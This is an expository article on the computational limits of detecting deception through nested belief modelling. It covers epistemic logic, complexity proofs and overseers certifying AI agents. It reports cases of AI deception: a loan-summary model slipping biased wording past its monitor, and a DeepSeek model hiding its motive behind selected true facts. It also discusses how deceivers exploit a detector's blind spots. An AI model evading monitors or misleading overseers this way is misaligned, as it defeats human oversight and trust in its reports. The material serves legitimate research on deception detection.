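# Computational limits on detecting deception through nested modelling of other agents

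## Modelling another agent's beliefs, and what counts as detecting deception

Nested modelling of other agents is reasoning about what another agent believes, including what it believes about oneself. A poker player does this when she asks what her opponent thinks she is holding. Logicians, game theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study the same kind of reasoning in software agents that negotiate, play games or watch one another. It can help detect deception, because an agent that can work out what a liar would believe and want has some chance of recognising one. But each added layer of belief requires more computation. As far as anyone knows, no computer could solve every case of some of the resulting problems in a reasonable time, and other problems have no general solution at all. These limits apply to both the deceiver and the agent trying to detect it, and it is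 not obvious which they hinder more.

A deceiver is an agent that acts to give another agent a false belief that benefits the deceiver. A detector is an agent that tries to tell whether another agent is deceiving it. An overseer is a detector with authority over the agent it watches, as a company has over its own AI system.

### Deceiving with the truth

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives philosophers' traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Some philosophers use a looser definition, under which Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Others also count keeping someone in a false belief that she would otherwise have lost. In all these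 versions "deceive" is a success verb, meaning that there is no deception without a false belief. It would be impractical for a detector to wait until the false belief exists, so the working definition above also covers attempts. Like the survey *AI Deception* (2025), it also requires a gain for the deceiver.

Intention makes deception hard to identify, because a speaker who passes on a mistake in good faith causes a false belief without deceiving anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and cannot do otherwise. A dog that whines at the door, and then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make the opponent think. Distinguishing the dog from the poker player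 requires varying what the victim believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, conditioning is the better explanation. The distinction is harder to draw for AI systems. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that learned, through rewards, to summarise loan applications. The rewards favoured some nationalities, and a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. The summaries alone are not enough to tell whether the model planned to mislead the monitor or acted on reflex.

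A detector can't replace this modelling with a check on whether statements are true, because true statements can deceive. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true but implies that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she had a date with him last night. In an old joke, Pavel tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because Pavel must have said Pinsk to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. Deceiving someone this way works only if the listener expects a lie.

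Bridewell and Isaac, in *Reasoning About Deceit*, make the same point with a used-car salesman who remarks that the wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, he may know nothing about the wheels, or the wheels may be fine and he may want to keep the customer's attention off the engine. Each possibility calls for a different next question. AI agents already mislead in the third way. *Trilemma* (2026) records a DeepSeek model that hid a personal reason for its choice of task behind other reasons that were true, and its private reasoning included the line "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts". A truth check misses all such cases, and it also produces false alarms by flagging honest agents who are merely wrong. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) say explicitly that their lie detector for language models targets statements the model believes to be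 false and leaves out misleading but true ones.

### Layers of belief

A detector often has to consider what the speaker believes and wants. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others and to reason from those attributions. Depth of modelling is the number of layers of "A believes that B believes" in an agent's model of others.

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated a shop where the layers are easy to see. An apple lies at the end of one corridor and an orange at the end of another. The buyer walks to one fruit and eats it, and the distance walked is subtracted from the buyer's payoff. The seller watches, then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The seller knows the distances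 but not the values.

A buyer who has no model of the seller takes whichever fruit is worth more to it after subtracting the steps walked. A seller who models this buyer can infer its preferences from where it walks. If the buyer walks 8 steps for the apple, the apple must be worth about 8 or more to it, so the seller charges just under 8.

Suppose the buyer now has a model of that seller. The buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. Fetching the orange would give the buyer a net reward of 0.5 now, but the seller would then charge nearly 9 for the next orange. So the buyer fetches the apple, at a net loss of 0.5. The seller then underestimates how much the buyer values oranges and lowers their price. The buyer has misled the seller without making any statement, and its immediate reward is one unit lower than if it had fetched the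 orange.

A seller one step further on believes that the buyer believes that the seller will draw this conclusion. It knows that such a buyer takes a nearby apple whatever its tastes, so it ignores that choice. But it treats a long walk to the apple as stronger evidence than before. Alon and colleagues number these agents from −1, for the buyer with no model of anyone, so this suspicious seller is at level 2, with three layers of belief. They also simulated a level-3 buyer, which had little opportunity left to deceive the seller.

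An agent at level *k* must solve |*M*|^*k* planning problems, where |*M*| is the number of models of the other agent that it considers possible. With 10 models, that makes 100 problems at level 2 and a million at level 6. People reason to an average depth of about one and a half levels, according to a large body of data on people playing games, reported in the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). Language models can go deeper when a test requires it. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested depths up to 10, Gemma 4 tended to fail only at levels 9 and 10, while Sonnet 4.6 fell one level short at depths beyond 4.

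### Four tasks under one name

People who call it intractable to model a deceiver may have any of four tasks in mind.

One modelling task is to work out what each agent believes after a series of known events. The classic example is a test for young children in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will think it is. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik, 2018) states this task as a formal problem with a starting situation, a list of events, and a yes-or-no question such as "does Sally believe that the marble is in the basket?" The input includes everything that happened and who saw it, which is more information than most deception detectors have.

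If Anne wants to fool Sally, her task is different. She knows the starting situation and her possible actions, and looks for a sequence of actions that ends with the marble in the box and Sally believing it is elsewhere. With 4 possible actions at each step, there are 16 two-step plans and about a million ten-step plans.

An overseer who wants a guarantee before releasing an agent has to show that no such plan exists. Formally, this is Anne's question with the answer "no" instead of "yes", but the difference is large in practice. Anne needs only one working plan, whereas the overseer needs an argument that covers every plan of every length.

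The last task is predicting what the other agent will do next. This can be much easier than knowing what it thinks. A shopkeeper with good records may know that eight in ten customers who walk far will pay a high price, without knowing what any of them believes. Prediction can also be harder. The buyer in the simulated shop chooses with some randomness, so even someone who fully knew its beliefs and tastes could give only the odds of each choice. A theorem about one of the four tasks does not carry over to the others without further argument.

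### Three ways to detect

A detector can try to infer intent by comparing how well a model of an honest agent and a model of a deceiver explain what it observed. Suppose that one agent in ten is a deceiver, and that a deceiver is three times as likely as an honest agent to do what this one just did. The probability that this one is a deceiver then rises from 10% to 25%. Estimating the factor of three takes much more computation than this update, because a competent deceiver chooses its actions with the detector's reasoning in view, and the detector has to simulate that. Bridewell and Isaac add that the detector must represent more than beliefs and desires. It also needs the ordinary norms of speech and the motive that overrides them, or it will mistake a friend's polite praise of one's singing for fraud or bad taste. The method fails when the detector lacks the right hypothesis. The naive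 seller in the shop never considers that a buyer might bluff, so no amount of evidence can lead the seller to suspect a bluff.

An agent that cannot model a deceiver may still notice that the deceiver's behaviour is abnormal. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a parasite that passes for an ant and enters the colony to steal food. Guards that know only how ants behave can tell that it isn't an ant, because it feasts when an ant would be working. They can do this without knowing what it is or what it wants, although the paper's formal definition of a deceptive policy includes both the false belief and the deceiver's payoff. A detector of this kind needs far less computation because it requires good models of normal agents but none of deceivers. However, it raises false alarms, since an honest agent with odd habits looks just as strange. A deceiver that knows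 what the guards expect can also avoid detection by behaving that way, although a parasite that has to work like an ant steals less.

The remaining way is to check the claim itself without modelling the speaker's beliefs. The customer has a mechanic look at the wheels. This works as well against a skilled liar as against a clumsy one. But in the previous examples the wheels are fine, so checking them doesn't expose the deception. Someone has to think to check what the speaker implied, which is that the whole car is sound. Some claims, such as an agent's account of its own intentions, also leave little to inspect.

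### What "hard" means

Complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the size *n* of the input. If it grows as *n*², an input of size 50 takes 2,500 steps. If it grows as 2^*n*, the same input takes about 10^15 steps, or 13 days at a billion steps per second, and an input of size 100 takes about 40 trillion years. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Theorists count these problems as tractable.

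NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For example, suppose a salesperson must visit 20 cities and return home within a set distance. Checking a proposed route takes 20 additions, but finding one by brute force means going through about 6 × 10^16 routes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but the question was still open in late November 2026, when The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described it as a major unsolved one. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 30-year-old assumption about how slow such problems must be, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), so "hard"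 should not be read as "exponential" here.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, with no separate limit on time. A program can reuse memory, so it may run for a very long time. For example, it can go through all of the roughly 10^15 settings of 50 on-off switches while storing only one setting at a time. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether a player can force a win in a game of bounded length, meaning that the player has a move such that for every reply there is another move, and so on to a win. PSPACE includes all of NP, and its hardest problems have no polynomial-time solution unless P equals NP.

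The classes *k*-EXPTIME lie beyond it, with running time bounded by a tower of *k* exponentials. For an input of size 5, one exponential gives 32 steps, two give about 4 billion, and three give a number with more than a billion digits. The hardest problems in these classes have been proved, without relying on any conjecture, to need more than polynomial time. Undecidable problems are harder still, because no algorithm always halts with the right answer. For example, a search through plans of length one, two, three and so on will find a plan if one exists, but will run forever if none does. While the search is running, an onlooker can't be sure which is the case.

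A finer analysis shows which features of a problem make it hard. If all the salesperson's cities lie on a circle, the best route goes round it, and van de Pol and colleagues point out that the problem stays fairly easy if only a few cities lie inside the circle. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of cities inside, meaning that the running time is polynomial apart from a factor that depends on that number alone. If the time were 2^*k* × *n*² for *n* cities with *k* of them inside, a thousand cities would take 32 million steps with 5 inside and about 10^21 with 50 inside.

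### Worst cases, and who has to face them

All these classes describe worst cases. A proof that a problem is NP-hard means that no method is both fast and right on every input, unless P equals NP. It doesn't show how common the hard inputs are. Small inputs may be easy, and so may everyday inputs with a helpful structure, such as a travelling salesman problem whose cities lie on a ring. An approximate answer may also be quick to compute when an exact one is not. Conversely, a problem in P can still take too long to solve in practice, since *n*^100 is a polynomial.

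That a problem is easy in typical cases, though, is less reassuring for a detector than for a delivery firm planning its routes. A deceiver can choose the moment and setting, and has every reason to choose ones in which the detector's reasoning fails, while nobody places the firm's stops to make its routes hard to plan.

The deceiver still has to find that setting, and the search may be as hard as the problem it hopes to exploit. The bluffing buyer profits only because it can compute what the seller will conclude from an apple. Without that computation, the buyer cannot tell a good bluff from a wasted walk, so the theorem that limits a seller's ability to unravel the bluff can also limit a buyer's ability to plan it. The deceiver's task may still be easier, because it needs only one plan it can work out, while the detector must handle whatever plan it meets. But the detector can also skip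 the modelling and check the claim directly, for example by calling a mechanic.

Deception can also occur without anyone planning it. The stick insect deceives without computing anything, and the loan model may have learned its slanted summaries gradually from rewards alone, without representing what the monitor would think. A proof that planning how to induce a false belief is hard therefore offers an overseer little protection against an agent that has learned to induce one.

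## Keeping track of who believes what: the cost of updating beliefs about beliefs

To judge whether Anne has deceived Sally, a detector must work out what Sally now believes. This can be intractable even with a full record of what happened and who saw it. Logicians usually do this with dynamic epistemic logic, a formal language for describing how events change both the facts and what agents believe about the facts and about one another.

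### Worlds, events and the product update

Dynamic epistemic logic starts from a possible-worlds model. Each world is one complete way things could be, described by the facts that are true in it. Each agent has links from each world to the worlds the agent would consider possible if that world were real. In a given world, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world the agent's links lead to from there.

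*On the Computational Complexity of Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (de Haan and van de Pol, 2018) gives the example of Ayla, who flips a coin, looks at it and hides it from Blair. The model has two worlds, heads and tails. Ayla knows the result, so her links lead from each world only to itself. Blair's links lead from each world to both. Blair therefore has no belief about how the coin landed, but believes that Ayla knows, because she knows it in both worlds. A statement such as "Blair believes that Ayla believes the coin shows heads" has modal depth 2, and checking it takes two steps, first along Blair's links and then along Ayla's.

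An event model looks similar, but has events in place of worlds. Its links show which events each agent thinks may have happened. Each event can have a precondition, which must be true for the event to happen, and a postcondition, which lists the facts it changes. The product update combines the two models in three steps:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true there. Every such pair is a world of the new model.
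2. Give an agent a link from one pair to another if it had a link between the two worlds and also has one between the two events.
3. Copy the facts from the old world, then apply the changes that the event makes.

Van de Pol and colleagues run the Sally–Anne story through a single update. At the start there is one world, *w*, in which the marble is in the basket and both girls know it. The event model covers Sally's absence and has two events. In *move*, Anne puts the marble in the box, and in *stay*, nothing happens to it. *Move* is what really happens. Anne's link from *move* leads back to *move*, but Sally's leads to *stay*, because she has no idea that anyone touched the marble. From *stay*, both girls' links lead back to *stay*. The update produces two worlds:

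| New world | Marble | Anne's link leads to | Sally's link leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (*w*, *move*), the real one | box | (*w*, *move*) | (*w*, *stay*) |
| (*w*, *stay*) | basket | (*w*, *stay*) | (*w*, *stay*) |

Sally's only link from the real world leads to a world where the marble is in the basket, so she falsely believes it is there. Anne's link from the real world leads back to the real world. Following Anne's link and then Sally's therefore leads to the world where the marble is in the basket, so Anne believes that Sally believes it is there. More deeply nested beliefs can be checked by following more of the same links, without adding worlds.

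The basic update can give Sally a false belief but can't correct it. Suppose she looks in the basket and finds it empty. That event has the precondition that the marble isn't in the basket, so the update deletes (*w*, *stay*), the only world she considered possible. Her links now lead to no world that could contradict a statement, so by the definition of belief she believes every statement. Richer versions of the logic avoid this by ranking worlds by plausibility, so that she can adopt a less plausible world when the evidence rules out the one she believed in. A detector needs one of these versions to model a victim who discovers the deception.

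### Why the general problem is hard

Van de Pol and colleagues call the general form of the Sally–Anne task Dynamic Belief Update. The problem is to decide whether a given statement about facts or beliefs is true after a sequence of event models has updated a possible-worlds model. They proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. This holds even if the detector knows exactly which world is real and no agent ever believes anything false.

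The proof translates another PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, into questions about belief. One such formula is "there is a value of *x* such that, for every value of *y*, *x* or *y* is true". It is true because setting *x* to true satisfies it whatever *y* is. If it began "for every value of *x*", it would be false, because *x* and *y* could both be false.

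The translation gives each variable its own agent. The starting model has a group of worlds representing the case where every variable is true. The first update copies this group and adds a version in which *x* is false, and the *x*-agent can't tell the two apart. The second update does the same for *y* to both groups, making four. With *m* variables, *m* small updates produce 2^*m* groups, one for each combination of values. A step along the *x*-agent's links can change only the value of *x*, so "there is a value of *x*" becomes "the *x*-agent considers it possible that". Likewise, "for every value of *y*" becomes "the *y*-agent believes that". The example becomes "the *x*-agent considers it possible that the *y*-agent believes that *x* or *y* is true".

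A fast method for answering belief questions would therefore give a fast way to decide all quantified Boolean formulas and solve every other problem in PSPACE. The updates have a short description, but each update doubles the size of the model. An algorithm can avoid storing the whole model by visiting its worlds one at a time, which saves memory but still takes exponential time.

### Asking shallower questions

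Van de Pol and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard with a single agent and a question of modal depth 1, so it can be hard without nested beliefs. Many cognitive scientists had suspected that nesting causes the difficulty, and it looks like the cause in the previous proof, where the question has a layer of belief for every variable.

For example, suppose a lamp is on in a closed room with 50 switches. Someone goes along the row and either turns each switch on or leaves it off, and Bob, outside, can't tell which. An electrician then applies a list of rules that Bob knows. Under one rule, the electrician might turn the lamp off unless switch 3 is on, switch 8 is off or switch 21 is on. Whether Bob considers it possible that the lamp is still on is a question about one person's beliefs about a lamp, but answering it means finding out whether any of about 10^15 switch settings satisfies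 all the rules. For rules of this kind, that is a standard NP-complete problem. The proof has the same structure, with one update for each switch and one for each rule. The number of events per update, the length of the preconditions and the length of the question stay fixed, however many switches there are.

Limiting both *e*, the largest number of events in any one update, and *u*, the number of updates, does make the problem tractable. Each update multiplies the number of worlds by at most *e*, so the final model has at most *e*^*u* times as many worlds as the first. A program can build this model and check the statement in it, which takes time *e*^*u* times a polynomial in the size of the input.

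If the story starts from one world and has 20 updates with two events each, the final model has at most 2^20 = 1,048,576 worlds. With three events each, the limit is 3^20 = 3,486,784,401. At 100 bytes per world, models of these sizes take about 105 megabytes and 349 gigabytes. If every update has only one event, because everyone sees exactly what happens, the number of worlds doesn't grow.

Limiting only the number of updates, or only the number of events per update, isn't enough. The lamp example has only two events per update, but it has many updates. Five updates with a thousand events each can produce 10^15 worlds. Merging updates doesn't help, because 20 updates with two events each become one update with about a million events.

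Van de Pol and colleagues also considered limits on the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the length of the preconditions and the length of the question. The only combinations they found that make the problem tractable include limits on both *e* and *u*, but they left two cases open. One limits agents, facts and precondition length, and the other limits facts, precondition length, updates and question length. They suggest that if either case proves intractable, adding a limit on depth might still make it tractable. But they define the length of a question to include its belief operators, so the second case already limits depth, and adding a depth limit could make a difference only in the first.

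### Change or nesting?

Van de Pol and colleagues conclude that the hard part of theory of mind may be reasoning about change rather than about minds in particular. One way to test this is to remove change and nesting separately. De Haan and van de Pol did some of this, and *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) added an important case. The table combines their results with older ones. It covers only cases where the agents' links express knowledge and the detector knows which event really happened.

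| What can happen | Agents | Form of the starting model | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any number | list of worlds | polynomial time |
| Public announcements | any number | list of worlds | polynomial time |
| Events that change no facts | one | list of worlds | polynomial time |
| Events that can change facts | one | list of worlds | NP-hard or worse |
| Announcements that only some agents hear in full | two | list of worlds | PSPACE-complete |
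| Nothing | any number | compact formula | PSPACE-complete |

The first row supports their conclusion, since even a very deeply nested question takes only polynomial time if nothing happens and the input lists every world. But change alone doesn't make the problem hard. Public announcements are changes too, and they can only remove worlds because everyone hears them. Events that change no facts are also easy to follow with just one agent, because the program needs to keep only the worlds the agent still considers possible and can merge any that have the same facts.

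With two agents, the problem can be hard even if the facts never change. In each announcement in the fifth row, as with Ayla's coin, one agent learns the result and the other learns only that the first one has. De Haan and van de Pol proved that a series of these announcements is enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete, even with only three basic facts. The difficulty in this case comes from agents seeing the same event differently.

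The last row doesn't fit the conclusion, because the problem is PSPACE-complete even though nothing changes. The input is a formula that describes the possible worlds without listing them, and 50 yes-or-no variables can describe 10^15 worlds. In the proof by Behnke and colleagues, each layer of knowledge in the question corresponds to one block of "for every" or "there is" in a quantified formula. The hard cases all involve a short description of an enormous number of situations, such as a sequence of partly hidden events or a compact formula.

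Nesting can still make questions harder to answer in these compact models. Answering a question with one layer can require deciding whether a formula is true for every setting of its variables, which is already intractable as far as anyone knows. Further layers can make the problem harder still, up to PSPACE-completeness when the number of layers is unlimited. Limiting depth can therefore make the problem easier without making it tractable. Depth matters more when an agent has to plan events instead of following them.

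None of this measures what people find difficult. Van de Pol and colleagues cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly from the fourth level of nesting onward, and one with a different result. They suggest that limited working memory may make nested beliefs hard for people, even where a computer would need only a few more steps. In everyday life *e* and *u* may be small enough for people to cope, but nobody has established this. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), an earlier version of their paper, they note that one researcher's formal versions of false-belief tests never needed more than four events in an action, but that this may only reflect how simple such tests are.

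### What model checkers manage in practice

A model checker is a program that decides whether a statement is true in a given model. A model checker that lists every possible world soon runs out of memory. In a standard puzzle, some children in a group have muddy foreheads, and each child can see every forehead but their own. With 40 children there are 2^40 worlds, or about 1.1 trillion, one for each combination of muddy and clean foreheads.

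Symbolic model checkers store a description instead of the list. For the 40 children, the description consists of 40 yes-or-no variables, a law defining which combinations are possible (at first, all of them), and a record of which 39 variables each child can see. SMCDEL works this way, and the instructions on Hackage's *smcdel* page include a three-child version of the puzzle written as a short text file. *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018), which generalised a method first presented in 2015, reports solving well-known puzzles much faster than earlier programs for this logic.

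Gattinger (2019), in *Towards Symbolic Factual Change in DEL*, extended the method to events that change facts and applied it to Sally and Anne. In this version's four events, Sally puts the marble in the basket, Sally leaves, Anne moves the marble, and Sally returns. At the end only three variables matter: whether Sally is in the room, whether the marble is in the basket, and whether Anne moved it. The law is that Sally is in the room, and that the marble is in the basket if and only if Anne didn't move it. Anne knows whether she moved it, and Sally assumes that Anne didn't. The program can then use ordinary Boolean logic to derive that Sally believes the marble is in the basket, without listing the worlds.

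This can't remove the worst case. SMCDEL stores its laws as binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that merge repeated parts and skip questions whose answers make no difference. The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of its questions. Suppose a law says that in at least one of 20 pairs of variables, both are true. If the diagram tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members, it needs a separate branch for each combination of the first 20 answers, which takes about 2.1 million nodes. Testing the pairs one at a time keeps the diagram small. Behnke and colleagues describe another algorithm that never needs much memory, but it may have to go through every combination of values one by one.

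Models also tend to be largest when agents know little, as Miedema and Gattinger (2023) observe in *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles*. In many examples, they add, most variables are irrelevant only at the start, so skipping them can save less memory as the story goes on. They tried diagrams that leave out variables that must be false, instead of variables that don't matter, and the right variant used significantly less memory on three classic logic puzzles. Such puzzles have exact rules about who can see what, which a log of messages between AI agents usually lacks.

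### Reading a long log

Suppose an overseer has a log of 500 messages between AI agents and wants to know whether one agent has misled another. All the agents saw 480 of the messages, so those add no possible worlds to the model of their beliefs. The other 20 were private, and the agents who didn't receive them think each could have said one of two things. If the model starts with one world, it can grow to about a million, which a computer can handle. With 40 private messages, it can grow to about 1.1 trillion worlds. These numbers stay the same even though the overseer has read every message, because the extra worlds represent what the agents think may have been said. The model is also just as large if the overseer asks only what one agent believes, rather than what it believes about another's beliefs.

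The overseer would gain more by reducing the number of private steps. It could require agents to send their messages to everyone, or occasionally publish the contents of private messages, which rules out the worlds in which they said something else. Both measures have drawbacks, since some messages are private for good reason and a deceiver would also learn from the disclosures.

The overseer can often split the problem up. If the 20 private messages concern 20 unrelated matters, it can model each one separately with two worlds, and needs 40 worlds in total instead of about a million. This fails when the matters are linked, as in the lamp example, where the rules tie the switches together and no switch can be settled alone. A deceiver therefore gains little from filling the log with unrelated private messages, but may gain more if what an agent believes about one message depends on what it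 believes about many others. Keeping track of those beliefs would be hard for the deceiver too, unless its own plan depends on only a few of them. Anne, for example, needs only two worlds to see that her trick has worked, but an overseer who doesn't know which messages belong to the trick may have to model them all.

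## Planning a false belief: undecidability and what a depth limit loses

*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) uses the example of a birthday present to show how planning changes when the goal includes someone's beliefs. A father has bought his daughter a present, which is waiting at the post office. He wants it at home and wrapped by tomorrow, without her knowing that he has it. If she is at home, he can't wrap it there, so he has to do it at the post office.

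Planting a false belief works the same way as keeping this secret. It uses private actions, which only some agents notice while the others believe nothing has happened. If the father phones a clerk to ask about the parcel, everyone who isn't on the call still believes there was no call.

### The plan existence problem

A planning task consists of a possible-worlds model with one world marked as real, a finite list of actions, and a goal. Each action is an event model with one event marked as the one that really happens, and an agent can carry it out only if that event's precondition is true in the real world. The goal is a formula about facts and beliefs, such as "the marble is in the box and Sally believes it is in the basket". A solution is a finite sequence of actions, each possible when its turn comes, after which the goal is true. The plan existence problem is to decide whether a task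 has a solution.

In ordinary planning, *n* yes-or-no facts allow at most 2^*n* situations, so a program can explore them all and stop. Beliefs about beliefs remove this limit. Bolander, Charrier and colleagues (2020), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning*, illustrate this with two generals who must attack together and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A decides to attack at dawn and sends the messenger to B. If he arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends him back to confirm. If he returns, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the confirmation arrived. The model starts with two worlds and gains one with every delivery. No belief state ever repeats, so two actions and three basic facts are enough to produce infinitely many belief states.

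### Where the problem becomes undecidable

Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, proved that the plan existence problem is undecidable with several agents. They translated Turing machines, a mathematical model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into planning tasks. Each non-blank cell becomes a possible world, each machine step becomes an action, and the goal can be reached if and only if the machine halts. No algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it halts, so none can decide for every planning task whether a plan exists.

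Researchers later looked for restrictions that make the problem decidable, mostly by limiting the modal depth of preconditions. "The marble is in the basket" has depth 0, and "Bob doesn't know Anne's number" has depth 1. The table shows the results for any number of agents. Bolander summarises the decidable cases, and the 2020 paper covers most of the undecidable ones.

| Preconditions of actions | What actions can change besides beliefs | Plan existence |
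|---|---|---|
| Facts only, in public and private announcements | Nothing | NP-complete |
| Facts only | Nothing | PSPACE-complete |
| Facts only | Facts, depending only on other facts | Decidable, in (*n*+1)-EXPTIME for a goal of depth *n* |
| Facts only | Facts, depending on beliefs of depth 1 | Undecidable |
| Beliefs of depth 1 | Facts, depending only on other facts | Undecidable |
| Beliefs of depth 1 | Nothing | Undecidable |

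The last row matters most for agents that only talk to one another, because ordinary honest speech has preconditions of depth 1. In Bolander's model of asking a question, the answer "yes" has the precondition that the speaker knows the answer is yes. A liar can say "yes" whether or not this holds, but a trusting listener takes the lie for an honest answer, so the model of the lie must also include an event with that precondition.

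### Achilleos's proof

The case in the last row was open until April 2026. Charrier, Maubert and Schwarzentruber had shown in *On the Impact of Modal Depth in Epistemic Planning* that preconditions of depth 2 make the problem undecidable even if no action changes any facts. The usual technique couldn't extend this result to depth 1, because it needs actions that change facts. One action records in a new fact whether some agent holds a certain belief, and later actions check that fact. Bolander and colleagues used this technique to rewrite tasks with preconditions of any depth as tasks with preconditions of depth at most 1.

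Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, found a way around this, starting from Post's Correspondence Problem. The input to that problem is a set of tiles, each with one string of digits on top and another on the bottom, such as these:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 00 |
| C | 011 | 11 |

The question is whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, has the same digits along the top as along the bottom. Here A, C, B, C works, because both rows read 101110011. No algorithm can answer this for every set of tiles. Achilleos turns any such set into a planning task:

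1. Two chains of worlds start from the real world, one for the top row and one for the bottom, and each further world in a chain stands for a digit. For every tile there is an action that adds its digits to the ends of the two chains.
2. Another action ends the building stage by deleting a marker world. After that, no action can add a tile.
3. The actions "remove 0" and "remove 1" delete the last digit of both chains if it is the right one. If either chain ends differently, the action leaves a mark of failure that no later action can erase.
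4. The goal is that both chains are empty and there is no mark of failure.

For the tiles above, a plan needs four actions to add tiles, one to end the building stage and nine to remove digits. A plan exists if and only if the tiles have a match. Achilleos adds digits without changing any facts by ending each chain in a loop of worlds from which the chain could continue in any way. The tile actions copy the worlds they need out of this loop. Preconditions of depth 1 are enough because the end of a chain can be identified by checking one link ahead.

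In the version with two agents, the links along a chain alternate between them, so a long row of digits is a long nest of uncertainty, in which one agent considers it possible that the other considers it possible that the first considers it possible, and so on. This nesting provides unlimited memory, as the tape does in a Turing machine. With only one agent, who always knows what it doesn't know, this memory isn't available. Actions that change no facts can then only delete worlds, so a plan never needs more steps than there are worlds, and the problem is NP-complete.

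It's hard to imagine real agents with beliefs like these, and Achilleos suggests that modal depth may be the wrong measure of difficulty. The problem becomes decidable if the plan has a maximum length, or if no two events in an action can be possible in the same world. In the second case, each world leads to at most one new world, so the model can't grow. Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, instead restrict how knowledge can nest. They assume that if Anne knows that Bob knows something, then Bob knows that Anne knows it. This suits cooperating agents that act in the open, but it is less useful against deceivers because it rules out secretly watching someone, and the underlying logic of knowledge doesn't allow false beliefs.

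### Finding a plan and ruling one out

The undecidability results are about planning, but they also imply a limit on oversight. If Anne has a way to fool Sally, she can find it by trying ever longer plans, as Bolander and Andersen note for planning in general. But an overseer who wants to certify that Anne has no such plan has no general procedure that gives the right answer in every case.

The undecidable tasks are about tapes and tiles, but they are easy to turn into tasks about deception. Given any planning task, we can add a marble that Sally knows is in the basket and that none of the task's actions affect. We then add one action, in which Anne moves the marble without Sally noticing, and make it possible only when the original goal is true. Anne can give Sally a false belief about the marble if and only if the original task has a solution. A procedure that could always tell whether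 Anne is harmless would therefore decide the plan existence problem.

Anne's advantage may matter little in practice. The shortest plan can be so long that she never finds it, and no one can compute in advance how long she might have to search. If someone could, the overseer could search that far and stop, and the problem would be decidable.

The overseer may also be able to certify the particular agent it has. If the agent's actions fit one of the decidable rows of the table, an algorithm can settle the question, given enough time. An algorithm can also settle it if the agent will take only a limited number of steps, because there are then finitely many plans.

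An overseer that only wants to know whether the agent has already deceived someone can check the one history it observed instead of considering all possible plans. This is the Dynamic Belief Update problem from the previous section. It can be intractable too, but it is always decidable.

But a history doesn't always reveal a plan that is under way. If Anne suggests that Sally go out for some air, she hasn't given Sally a false belief about the marble, but she may have taken the first step towards doing so. Deciding whether Anne could go on to fool Sally is the plan existence problem again, with the current situation as the starting point.

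### Planning with limited depth

One way to make planning decidable is to limit how many layers of belief the planner tracks. *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Burigana and Montali, 2024) does this with a relation called *b*-bisimulation. Two belief states are 0-bisimilar if the same facts are true in their real worlds. They are *b*-bisimilar if, in addition, every world an agent considers possible in either state has a counterpart, matching it to depth *b* − 1, that the same agent considers possible in the other. Two states are *b*-bisimilar if and only if every formula of depth up to *b* has the same truth value in both.

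After each action, the planner replaces the resulting state with a smallest one that is *b*-bisimilar to it. For example, suppose a single agent's links form a chain of *b* + 1 worlds, and the same fact is true in all of them. One world with a link to itself can replace the chain, because no formula of depth up to *b* distinguishes the loop from the chain. The replacement is unique, so the planner can recognise a state it has visited before by checking whether its replacement is identical to an earlier one.

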